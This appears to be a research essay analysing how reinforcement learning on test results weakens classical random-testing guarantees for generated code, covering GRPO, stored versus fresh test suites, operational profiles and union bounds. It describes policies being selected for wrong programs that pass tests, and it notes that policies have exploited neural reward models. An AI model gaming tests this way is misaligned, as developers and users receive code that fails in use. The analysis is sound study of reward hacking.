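# Why optimization pressure weakens random-testing guarantees for code rewards

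## Random tests as a reward for generated code

Reinforcement learning from test results trains a language model to write computer programs. The model writes several programs for the same task, a computer runs each one on test inputs, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that programs like those that passed become more likely. A short piece of code called the test generator draws many of the test inputs at random. Random testing is much older than language models, and a classical formula gives the chance that a faulty program passes all the tests. A newer question is how useful that formula remains once a model has trained against the tests.

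The training method is now common. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) survey more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and advise developers to base the reward for generated code on execution whenever they can check the output. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat the basic method as settled: have the model write a program, run the program on tests the model cannot see, and reward the model if the program passes.

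### How a test result becomes a training signal

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Here, the policy produces each possible program for a given task with some probability, and training changes those probabilities.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case of using test results as a reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that at each training step of the first version, R1-Zero, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. For programming-contest questions, a compiler can run the answer against a suite of predefined test cases, and the outcome determines a numerical reward. The team did not use neural networks to score reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit such scorers during large-scale training.

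The algorithm that turns rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it grades on a curve. For each answer in a group it computes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of answers to the same question, r_i is the reward of answer i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage A_i is therefore how far an answer's reward is above or below the group average, measured in standard deviations. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. To limit the change, GRPO clips the effect of any large shift in an answer's probability and penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference model.

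Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one program passes, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of the update, so an evenly split group produces the largest one. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which all programs pass or all fail.

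The advantage formula uses only rewards, so a wrong program that passes all its tests (a false pass) gets the same advantage as a correct program in the same group, and the policy becomes more likely to write it again. This kind of selection is usually called "optimization pressure", and training applies it many times. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers across mathematics, code and other subjects.

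The simplest reward for generated code is all or nothing. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) defines it, for a test suite assumed to be ideal, as 1 if the program returns the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) instead rewards the share of tests passed, and notes that no finite suite establishes correctness on every input. The argument about random tests applies most directly to the all-or-nothing reward.

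### Where the random inputs come in

A test needs an input and an oracle, which decides whether the output is right. People can write both by hand, but this is slow, and He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *HARDTESTGEN* that the human-written tests for most contest problems are proprietary. So developers use programs to generate the inputs, and they get the verdict in one of two main ways.

In property-based testing, the developer states a property that every correct output must have, and the computer checks it on many generated inputs. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the developer checks only the order, a function that always returns an empty list passes.

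Weak properties are also a problem in practice. *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) used GRPO, with groups of 16, to train a policy to use unfamiliar software libraries. A program earned 0.7 for returning a value of the right type and the full execution reward of 1.0 for passing property-based tests. Kadam's system derived these tests automatically from the libraries' type annotations and source code, and the printed examples use small fixed inputs rather than random draws. Of the programs that passed, 91.2% also matched the output of a reference solution; at the hardest level, whole programs, 76.6% did.

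Differential testing doesn't require a stated property. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes the method as running several implementations of the same specification on the same input. If their outputs differ, at least one has a bug. When one of them is a trusted reference program, the bug is presumed to be in the other. For example, a developer can compare a sorting function's output with that of the standard library's sort on as many random lists as they want to run.

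Both techniques need valid inputs, and for many tasks random characters are not valid. A geometry problem, for example, may require points that form a convex polygon. The common solution since 2025 has been to have a language model read the problem and write an input generator. In the pipeline by He and colleagues, a model writes a function that takes no arguments and returns one random valid input, and the function is run 20 times. Up to eight human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and the pipeline relies on those that agree with each other on more than 90% of the inputs. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects 80 ordinary inputs and 20 corner cases per problem from model-written generators and keeps an input only if two known-good solutions give the same output. Chambon and colleagues use ten generators per problem, sample 15 candidate tests from each, and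 filter them by agreement among human solutions. All three groups used the resulting tests as rewards in reinforcement learning.

A test can miss a bug because its input doesn't trigger the bug or because its oracle accepts incorrect output. *HarnessLLM* (2025), which trains a model to write input generators and the assertions that check outputs, distinguishes these two failures in its reward. A test program earns 0.1 if its inputs make a correct and a buggy program produce different outputs, even if its assertions fail to tell the two apart. The argument about random tests concerns inputs that don't trigger the bug, so it holds even with a perfect oracle.

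He and colleagues give an example in which random inputs fail to expose a slow program. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path edge by edge, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Randomly generated trees are shallow, with an expected depth that grows only as the logarithm of their size, so the naive program is fast enough on them. To expose it, a tester needs a large tree that is nearly a chain, which a generator of random trees will almost never produce. He and colleagues therefore add generators to their pipeline that target the likely flaws in incorrect or slow solutions.

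### Stored tests and fresh tests

A developer can generate the random test inputs once and store them, or generate new ones for every program the policy writes. This choice changes the reward a faulty program receives.

Suppose a sorting program fails on 1% of the lists the generator draws, and the reward requires 100 passes out of 100. The chance that 100 random lists all miss the fault is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the generator draws fresh lists each time, the program earns the reward about 37% of the times the policy writes it. If the developer instead draws the lists once and stores them, there is a 37% chance that none of them reveals the fault, in which case the program earns the reward every time the policy writes it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) likewise observes that, with suites in actual use, a wrong program that passes once passes on every later attempt.

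Most of the published pipelines store their tests. Guo and colleagues describe their test cases as predefined, and He, Fu, Chambon and their colleagues used test suites that were complete before training began. Storing tests is understandable because filtering inputs against several reference solutions takes a lot of computation and, as He and colleagues point out, training involves testing hundreds of programs per problem. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) uses no reference outputs and bases the reward on the outputs that the policy's own programs give on shared inputs. Yet it also generates those inputs once per problem and reuses them at every step.

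Even when a test uses fresh inputs, they may all come from a fixed generator, which limits what they can cover. *DIFUZZI* (2026), for example, measures how closely a program's behaviour matches a reference, for assessment rather than training. A language model writes one generator per reference program, and the tool reuses it for every candidate. A search then looks for up to 1,000 distinct inputs by default, favouring those that exercise new parts of the code, but it can only find inputs that the generator can produce.

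*Code-A1* (2026) goes further by changing the source of the tests during training. A second model writes new tests and gets a higher reward when they are harder for the policy than the old ones. The policy's reward is the average of its pass rates on the new tests and on stored past failures, if there are any for that task. The classical formula is for a fixed generator, so it only partly applies to a system like this.

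### A sorting task

A hypothetical task is to write a function that sorts a list of integers. The test generator picks a length from 0 to 50, fills a list with random integers, and passes it to the candidate program and to a correct reference sort. The candidate earns 1 if it agrees with the reference on all n lists and 0 otherwise. When people later use the function, 5% of their lists have more than 50 elements.

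One of the policy's programs correctly sorts every list of up to 50 elements but fails on every longer one. The program could look ordinary. Many sorting routines use one method for short lists and another for long ones, so a mistake in the code for long lists could cause this failure.

The test distribution, D, gives the probability that the generator produces each input. The use distribution, U, which older texts call the operational profile, gives the probability that each input occurs when people run the program. A program's failure set is the set of inputs on which it gives a wrong result, and its failure rate, θ, is the probability that a random input falls in that set. This rate depends on the distribution the input is drawn from, so θ_D is the failure rate under D and θ_U is the failure rate under U. For this program the failure set is all lists longer than 50, so θ_D is 0 and θ_U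 is 0.05. The program fails one call in twenty in use, but it passes any number of the generator's tests, stored or fresh, and earns the same reward as a perfect sort.

A second program could also fail on 5% of users' lists, but for reasons unrelated to length, so that it fails on 5% of the generator's lists too. A hundred random tests would miss that fault with a probability of about 0.6%. They never catch the first program's fault, although both programs fail users equally often.

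Real test generators also contain hard-coded limits like the limit of 50. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) includes the prompt DeepSeek used to have a model write test generators for contest problems, as it prepared example solutions for the stage before reinforcement learning. One generator in the prompt makes ten strings of exactly 10,000 letters each, and another draws lengths from 1 up to a cap just under 100,000. These limits are sensible for that problem, whose statement caps the total length at 100,000, but a general-purpose function seldom comes with a stated limit on its inputs.

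### The argument in four premises

The case against taking the classical formula at face value runs as follows.

1. The classical bound concerns failures under the test distribution. A program with failure rate θ_D passes n independent random tests with probability (1−θ_D)^n, and θ_U does not appear in the expression.
2. To read the bound as protection in use, one has to assume that faults lie without regard to the test distribution, so that a program which rarely fails on the generator's inputs will also rarely fail on the users'.
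3. Training selects programs by their test results. Programs whose faults lie where the generator rarely samples pass more often than programs whose faults lie elsewhere, so the assumption can fail.
4. The bound then overstates the protection that the tests give to the people who run the code.

The sorting program was built to fit this argument, so it is not evidence that trained policies behave this way. Each premise needs its own test, mathematical where possible and experimental otherwise. The following sections discuss the premises in order.

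## What the classical bound says and what it assumes

Premise 1 is arithmetic, and premise 2 is about what people infer from it. Working through the short derivation step by step shows which conditions the bound depends on.

### The miss probability

Take one program and leave it unchanged. An input drawn from the test distribution D falls in the program's failure set with probability θ_D, so the program passes a single test with probability 1−θ_D. If the tester draws n inputs independently, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that the program passes every test is

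(1−θ_D)^n

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) derives the same formula by treating the tests as Bernoulli trials, which are independent and all have the same chance of failure.

A tester who wants a miss probability of at most δ can solve (1−θ_D)^n ≤ δ for n:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1−θ_D)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / θ_D

The approximation is close for small failure rates and always slightly overestimates the number of tests needed, so it is safe to use. Catching a fault that is half as frequent takes about twice as many tests.

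Testers often need to use the formula in reverse, to find which failure rates are implausible after n passes and no failures. A program with a failure rate above 1−δ^(1/n) would pass all n tests with probability below δ, so 1−δ^(1/n) is an upper bound on the failure rate with confidence 1−δ.

*Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) includes an example in which 45 tests without a failure give 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The formula gives the same number of tests, since 0.95^44 is 0.105 and 0.95^45 is 0.099, so 45 is the smallest number that brings the miss probability under 10%. The approximation gives 46.1.

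At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or almost exactly 3. This gives the "rule of three", which is that after n passes, the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 passes, the bound is about 0.3%. Voas, Voas and Miller, in *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, propose using the same bound to set insurance premiums for software, and give 0.00299 for 1,000 passes.

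| Passes without a failure | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.459% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00046% |

Even taken at face value, the bound guarantees little for small test suites. The pipeline by He and colleagues runs its basic random generator 20 times per problem, and a program that fails on one generated input in eight could still pass all 20 tests. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, calculate that it takes about 4.6 million passes to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once per million runs.

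Littlewood and Wright explain that "95% confidence" describes the procedure, meaning that 95% of the bounds testers compute this way will lie above the true failure rate. It does not mean that a particular program's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound. The figure also applies only to a single test of a single program. Littlewood and Wright were writing about a nuclear reactor's protection system, which had to handle 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure to show a failure probability below one in a thousand. (The exact number for 99% confidence is 4,603.) They point out that if operators kept repeating the 4,603-emergency test, the system would eventually pass even if nobody repaired it. Reinforcement learning has a related problem because the reward selects the programs that pass from a large number of attempts.

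### What the proof uses and what it leaves out

The proof requires the inputs to be independent of each other and of the program. The simplest way to meet the second condition is to finish the program before drawing the inputs. If somebody instead draws 1,000 lists, stores them, and then writes a sorting function that handles exactly those lists, the function is certain to pass, however high θ_D is. Training against a stored suite falls between these two cases, because every update depends on how earlier programs did on the same inputs. Drawing fresh inputs after the policy writes each program meets the second condition for each program separately.

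The proof also assumes that every test verdict is correct. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) show in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that, without very strong assumptions about error detection, more testing may not raise confidence as high as the tester wants. If an oracle always accepts a certain wrong output, more tests will not expose it.

The proof depends on the faults only through θ_D, the probability that an input drawn from the generator triggers a failure. The inputs on which a sorting function fails might all have the same length, be scattered at random, or have been chosen by someone who had read the generator's source code. In each case, if they make up 1% of what the generator produces, 100 fresh tests miss them all with a probability of about 37%. With fresh random tests and a correct oracle, a saboteur can raise that probability only by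 lowering θ_D.

But θ_D can be zero, as it is for the sorting program that fails only on lists of more than 50 elements. The formula is still correct in that case, but it gives a miss probability of 1 and so offers no protection.

Premise 1 therefore holds, because the bound is a theorem about θ_D that is valid for every failure set. People who run the code want to know either how often it will fail for them or whether it is correct, and answering either question requires more than the bound.

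### Drawing tests from the operational profile

The two failure rates add up the same set of inputs with different weights. If F is the failure set, then

θ_D = Σ D(x) and θ_U = Σ U(x), with both sums over the inputs x in F

If the tester draws inputs from the use distribution, D and U are the same, so the two sums are equal whatever F is. This was the classical way to infer behavior in use from test results, and it requires no assumption about where faults lie. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call it operational testing and stress that the inputs must truly represent operational use.

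In the reactor test, for example, the engineers defined types of emergency, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and gave each type a probability distribution over details like the size and position of the break. The utility company had a simulator that both sides accepted as statistically representative of real emergencies.

Few programs get this treatment. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, list the usual obstacles: new products have no usage data, usage changes over time, and users have different habits. They single out reusable components as those whose usage is especially hard to predict. Much of the code that policies write in training is reusable in this way, since a function that sorts a list could end up in almost any program.

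Substituting a convenient distribution for the real one can go badly wrong. Hamlet's examples are a program that processes radar signals and one that processes a payroll file. Real signals and payroll records are highly structured, and uniformly random data has almost no structure, so a uniform generator might never produce an input that could occur in practice. He suggests using live signals and historical files instead.

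*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives one of the most explicit accounts of how reliability bounds change when a program is tested under one input distribution and used under another. It starts with a single fault that causes a failure with probability λ per run. The chance that the fault stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next run is λ(1−λ)^T. This is largest when λ = 1/(T+1), where it is just below 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. After 1,000 tests, the chance is therefore under 0.037% whether the fault is common or rare, because a common fault will probably have shown up already and a rare one is unlikely to cause a failure on the next run. This bound holds only while the inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

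To carry the bound over to a new distribution, Bishop has to assume something about location. He supposes that each fault sits in one segment of the code, that it causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs, and that every line of executable code is equally likely to contain a fault. The bound then has to be multiplied by

S = Σ (L_j / L) × (q′_j / q_j)

Here L_j is the number of lines in segment j, L is the total number of lines, and q_j and q′_j are the rates at which the segment runs in testing and in use.

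His smallest example has a ten-line opening segment followed by two ten-line branches. If test runs are split evenly between the branches and users take one branch 99% of the time, S is 1 and the bound is unchanged. If 99% of test runs take one branch and use is split evenly, S is 17.2. The rarely tested branch contributes nearly all of that because it runs 50 times as often in use as in testing.

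If testing never reaches a branch, its q_j is 0 and S has no finite value. This would happen if a sorting function had separate code for lists of more than 50 elements and the generator stopped at 50. Bishop's assumption that all lines are equally likely to be faulty is also the clearest example of premise 2, because it spreads the faults over the program regardless of which parts the tests exercise.

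### Hamlet's objections

Hamlet thought a matching distribution was not enough. He argued that a large program may consist mostly of special cases, with its behaviour on one input unrelated to its behaviour on the next. In his view, the statistical theory assumes that a program is uniform enough for good behaviour in a heavily used area to be evidence about a seldom-used one, and this assumption fails for such a program.

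The bound on the overall failure rate doesn't need uniformity. A program that passes 1,000 tests drawn from U has a failure rate in use below 0.3%, at 95% confidence, no matter how many special cases it contains. Uniformity becomes necessary for a claim about one of those special cases. If one run in 1,000 uses a certain feature, that feature could fail every time and the program would still be within the bound. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 tests uses the feature.

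Hamlet made a related point about faults deep inside a program. The tester chooses inputs to the whole program, and earlier code transforms them before they reach an internal routine. Evenly spread inputs can therefore send some routine the same value repeatedly. Hamlet compares this to drawing balls from an urn with a magnet and concluding that every ball is silver, when the urn also holds brass ones. Drawing the program's inputs from U doesn't cover its parts evenly, but estimating the overall failure rate in use doesn't require even coverage.

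One of Hamlet's remarks about factories reads differently now that test results can shape the code. An inspector can calculate a failure rate from units picked at random, by which Hamlet means "without correlation to the production process". Suppose a component arrives in batches of ten and the last one in each batch is always damaged. An inspector who takes every tenth finished product will find either that all of them fail or that none do, when the true rate is one in ten. Hamlet was describing manufactured goods, and he went on to reject the comparison with software. Still, reinforcement learning on test results creates a correlation of this general kind, because the results alter the process that produces the next programs. Although drawing fresh inputs makes the individual tests independent of each program, the programs still depend on the generator.

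In the other remark, Hamlet asks the reader to "imagine the programmer as an antagonist". If such a programmer knew how the tests would be chosen, he writes, they could adjust the program to pass the tests while leaving it wrong. He was discussing debug testing, in which testers pick inputs that tend to expose common mistakes, rather than random testing, and he hoped that a theory of release testing could ignore how the software was developed. When tests are drawn at random, an antagonist can't know the individual inputs in advance. But someone who knew only that the generator produces inputs of at most 50 elements could still write the faulty sorting program from the previous section.

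### Models of where faults lie

Other researchers wrote their assumptions about fault location into models. Most of them wanted to settle a practical question: is it worth dividing the possible inputs into classes and testing each class (partition testing), or is it just as good to draw from all the inputs at once? In these models a random input falls in class i with probability p_i, and class i has its own failure rate θ_i. The overall rate is then

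θ_D = Σ p_i θ_i

An assumption about where failures occur becomes an assumption about how the θ_i relate to the p_i. If classes that the generator rarely samples have unusually high failure rates, θ_D will be low even for a program with many faults.

Duran and Ntafos published the best-known model, described by Hamlet and Taylor, in 1984. It draws the p_i from a uniform distribution. Regardless of its p_i, each class has a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98% and a 98% chance of a rate below 4.9%. Faults are therefore as likely to occur in a well-sampled class as in a rarely sampled one. With 25 or 50 classes and one test per class, partition testing was only slightly better than the same number of random tests. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over the classes.

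Hamlet and Taylor found this so surprising that they looked for conditions under which it would fail. They varied the share of bad classes, how bad they were, and the numbers of classes and tests, but random testing always remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Then they changed the assumption about location and made classes with high failure rates less likely to receive a random input. As they strengthened this link, the chance that random tests found a failure fell from 58% to 47%, while the chance for partition testing stayed between 64% and 71%.

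The experiment partly supports premise 2. A link between faults and neglected classes does weaken random tests, but the loss is moderate here because the link is moderate and the programs have a high failure rate, about 4% of inputs in the original model. The result is consistent with the classical formula, because moving faults into neglected classes lowers θ_D, which raises the miss probability the formula gives. Hamlet and Taylor imposed the link by hand, so their simulation can't show how often it arises in real programs, let alone in programs from a trained policy.

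Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argues against treating the failure rates as known numbers and instead models them as independent random variables with equal expectations. The actual rates may differ between classes, but before testing there is no reason to expect more faults in one class than in another, however rarely the generator samples it. Under this assumption, with k classes, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a fault.

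A constructed case shows where the factor comes from. There are 20 classes, and nearly all random inputs fall in one of them. Each class independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise never fails. Twenty random tests nearly all land in the big class, so they find a fault about 1% of the time. One test in each class finds a fault if any class fails, which happens 1−0.99^20, or about 18%, of the time. The ratio of the second rate to the first approaches 20 as each class's chance of failing approaches zero.

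The faults in this example are spread evenly over the classes, but random tests still do badly because the generator samples some classes much more often than others. A program can therefore have θ_D near zero and a serious fault among inputs the generator rarely produces, even if neither training nor an adversary put it there.

### From "no failure seen" to "probably correct"

Hamlet distinguishes a program that is "probably correct" from one that is merely unlikely to fail in use. He wanted to establish the first without an operational profile. He borrowed a result from Leslie Valiant's theory of machine learning about how many random draws it takes to see every kind of object in a collection. If failures are one kind of object and a long series of draws produces none, the collection probably contains none.

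The attempt failed. Hamlet and Taylor later reported errors in Valiant's calculation and in a published version of Hamlet's, and derived a corrected formula. It bounds the fraction of inputs that fail, at a given confidence, but doesn't give the probability that none do. In the simplest case, with only one kind of successful run, it reduces to the classical (1−p)^N. Passing tests can't establish more than this by itself, because a program that fails on one input in a trillion will almost certainly pass a million tests, just as a correct program would.

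Calculating the probability that a program is correct, or a probability distribution for its failure rate, requires a probability assigned before the tests. The Bayesian formulas in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) explicitly combine the test results with the input distribution and prior assumptions about how likely the software is to fail.

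Littlewood and Wright work through a simple version in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n passes, the chance of no failure in the next m runs is

(n+1) / (n+m+1)

After 4,602 passes, the chance of another 1,000 runs without a failure is 82%. The chance of another 4,602 without a failure is only about 50%. They use this to warn against a common reading of the classical bound, in which an engineer with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 acts as if the rate were 0.001. The bound gives no information about how high the rate could be in the remaining 1%.

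In this version, no amount of testing makes the program "probably correct", because a uniform prior assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. That probability is still zero after a billion passes. An analyst who wants a nonzero probability of correctness must include one in the prior.

When tests are drawn from the use distribution, the prior concerns only the total failure rate and assumes nothing about where the faults lie. Their location matters when the two distributions differ. Miller and colleagues allow the estimate to be adjusted when assumptions about the input distribution change, and *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure*, a study of their model, treats a mismatch between test and use as one of its three main issues. But a program is equally likely to pass tests on lists of up to 50 elements whether or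 not it mishandles longer ones, so any conclusion about longer lists has to come from prior beliefs about how behaviour on short and long lists is connected.

A natural prior for a trained policy is the mix of programs it writes. Suppose that half of them are correct and that every faulty one fails on 1% of the generator's inputs. After 100 fresh tests, all the correct programs and 37% of the faulty ones have passed, so 73% of the programs that pass are correct. If the faulty half instead fails only on inputs the generator never produces, all the programs pass the same 100 tests, and the share of correct ones is still 50%. Training changes the mix, so a prior based on programs from early in training, or on programs written by people, may not fit the policy later on.

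### A guarantee that holds wherever the faults are

The classical formula for random testing does not depend on where the faults lie, and neither does testing from the operational profile. Work on proportional sampling proves an improvement over random testing for every possible failure set.

Proportional sampling divides the possible inputs into classes that don't overlap and gives each class a number of tests proportional to its size, drawn uniformly from within the class. Chen and colleagues report that this is at least as likely to find a failure as random testing, which draws the same number of tests uniformly from all the inputs, "no matter where the failure-causing inputs are located". They also report that any other allocation does worse than random testing for some program.

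The first half follows because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights. With n_i tests in class i, the miss probability is the product of the terms (1−θ_i)^(n_i). Its n-th root is the geometric mean of the pass rates 1−θ_i, with weights n_i/n. When those weights match the class sizes, the arithmetic mean is the overall pass rate, 1−θ, so the miss probability is at most (1−θ)^n.

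For example, suppose a program fails only on inputs in one class, which contains 10% of all inputs, and it fails on 20% of that class. Its overall failure rate is then 2%. Fifty random tests miss the fault with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. Proportional sampling puts five of the fifty tests in that class and misses the fault with probability 0.8^5, or 33%.

As in this example, the gain is often small, and there is none if every class has the same failure rate. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, in which a refined form of the method improved on random testing by 7.5% on average, with gains on individual programs ranging from negligible to 27%. They deny that proportional sampling is the best way to test. A tester who has some idea where the faults are should put more tests there. When the proportions don't come out as whole numbers, the guarantee holds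 only approximately.

The guarantee has two further limits for a trained policy. First, it is relative to random testing over the same set of inputs. If that set stops at lists of 50 elements, neither method can find a fault that occurs only in longer lists, and "at least as good" is true but useless. Second, Chen and colleagues take the program as given, so the number of failing inputs is fixed and independent of the testing strategy. This is reasonable for finished software, and the theorem still applies to any single program that a policy writes. But a policy trained against proportional sampling would write different programs from one trained against plain random tests, and the theorem does not compare those two sets of programs.

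### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is right about most code rewards but too broad as a description of the classical theory. When a tester draws the inputs from actual use, the step from θ_D to θ_U needs no assumption about where the faults lie. Such an assumption is needed when the test and use distributions differ, or when the claim is about a part of the program that the tests rarely reach. In the training pipelines described earlier, a language model typically writes the generator from the problem statement, and nothing ensures that the generated inputs resemble those in actual use. Inferring reliability in use from passed tests then requires an assumption such as Bishop's, that lines of code are equally fault-prone, or Duran and Ntafos's, that class sizes and failure rates are unrelated. The alternative is a limit on how much more likely any input is in use than in testing,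 which the next section discusses.

Some papers instead assume that the tester doesn't know which inputs fail. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) assumes that nobody knows in advance whether a given input reveals an error, since otherwise there would be no need to test. Chen and colleagues likewise assume a complete lack of information about the failing inputs, and take this as a reason not to favour some inputs over others. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but the assumption only describes what the tester knows. Faults can be closely tied to the generator even when the tester knows nothing about them.

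The assumption that faults are unrelated to the test generator is plausible for code written by people who never see the generator, but it is doubtful even then, because programmers often forget the same unusual inputs that a generator seldom produces. Hamlet and Taylor warned that the assumptions in their own models might be wrong and that only empirical studies could validate them. Their models also fix the failure rates before testing begins, and the test results never affect those rates. In reinforcement learning the results do affect them, so an assumption that suited an untrained model could become false during training.

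## Which guarantees hold for a program selected by its reward

According to premise 3, training favours programs whose faults the generator rarely triggers. Only experiments can show whether this happens in practice, but the possible damage can be calculated. If the generator draws fresh inputs for every program, the bound on θ_D holds however training selected the program. But people also conclude from the bound that a program which passed is probably correct and that it will rarely fail in use, and selection can undermine both conclusions.

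### Many attempts

A policy in training makes so many attempts that some faulty programs will pass by luck. Suppose it writes 10,000 programs that each fail on 5% of the generator's inputs. Each one passes 100 fresh tests with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.59%, so about 59 pass on average. With 200 tests, the average falls to 0.35.

The general rule comes from the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If M programs each have a failure rate of at least θ, the chance that any of them passes n fresh tests is at most M(1−θ)^n. This is below δ if

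n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / θ

The number of tests needed per program grows with the logarithm of the number of programs. A tester needs 90 tests to be 99% sure of catching a single program with a 5% failure rate. To be equally sure of catching all of 10,000 such programs, the tester needs 270 tests for each. For 5.3 million programs, about the number of answers R1-Zero wrote during training, the tester needs 392 tests for each.

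The programs don't have to be independent for this bound to hold. The policy can use the results of its earlier programs to write the next one. Because the generator draws new inputs only after that program is finished, the chance of a lucky pass is still at most (1−θ)^n. The same limit would apply to each of a saboteur's 10,000 attempts.

*CVeDRL* (2026) applies this kind of union bound to the use of generated tests for choosing one program from many candidates. In its analysis, a wrong program passes K assertions with probability (1−pc)^K, where p is the chance that a test reaches the defective code and c is the chance that the assertion detects the error. A fault that 10% of tests reach and half of the assertions detect is as hard to catch as one that 5% of tests reach and every assertion detects.

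If nobody knows in advance how many attempts there will be, the tester can give later programs more tests. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (Chen, Lii and colleagues, 2015) uses a schedule from the learning theorist Dana Angluin for checking a series of candidate models of a program. The i-th candidate needs (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/θ tests. Each candidate gets half as much of the error allowance δ as the one before, so the total never exceeds δ. With θ = 5% and δ = 1%, the tenth candidate needs 231 tests, but the 10,000th needs almost 139,000. If the allowance shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/i², the 10,000th candidate needs only 471.

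### Reused tests

The calculation above no longer works with a stored suite, because earlier results on the same inputs shape the programs the policy submits later. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem for data analysts who keep checking new hypotheses against one held-out data set.

One solution is to apply the union bound to every program the policy could have written, since the suite has no influence on that list. There are at most 2^L programs of L bits. The chance that any of them with a failure rate of at least θ passes the stored suite is at most 2^L(1−θ)^n, which is below δ if

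n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / θ

A 100-character program takes up 800 bits at eight bits per character. At the 5% and 99% levels, the stored suite would need about 11,200 tests to cover all programs of that size, compared with 90 fresh tests for a single program. For 1,000 characters, it would need about 111,000. The numbers differ because fresh tests have to rule out only the programs the policy submits, whereas a reused suite has to rule out every program the policy might have submitted in response to the suite.

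The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but far fewer are often enough. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that counts symbols instead of bits and applies it to recovering a hidden rule from labelled examples. For one rule, based on a cellular automaton, the bound gives no guarantee with 1,000 examples and guarantees 98.5% accuracy with 100,000. Yet the paper's method found a program with 100% test accuracy from only 200 examples. A language model proposed up to five programs after seeing half of the examples, and the method used the other half to choose among them. Because the model never saw the second half or its results, choosing among k proposals weakened the guarantee only by a term in log k, much as with fresh tests.

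A tester can also count the bits a policy has learned about the suite, instead of the programs it could write. Dwork and colleagues show that if an analyst has learned k bits about a data set, the chance that the next analysis goes wrong is at most 2^k times the chance on fresh data. An all-or-nothing reward gives one bit per program. Suppose a policy has submitted 16 programs for the same problem on each of ten occasions, and has learned nothing about the suite except these 160 rewards. Replacing L with 160 in the formula gives about 2,300 tests to cover the next program it writes.

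This count is also pessimistic, because most sequences of passes and fails are unlikely or uninformative. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), an AI agent sees only whether each machine-learning model it submits beats its previous best. Seven improvements among 50 submissions can be arranged in about 14 million ways, equivalent to 24 bits rather than 50. With 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

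In theory, reuse can do severe damage when the reward is a score. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives a sequence of k adaptively chosen models for which the measured error on n examples is wrong by about √(k/n). If the choices had not depended on earlier scores, the figure would be about √(log k / n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these come to about 32 and 3 percentage points. But in practice, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary reuse.

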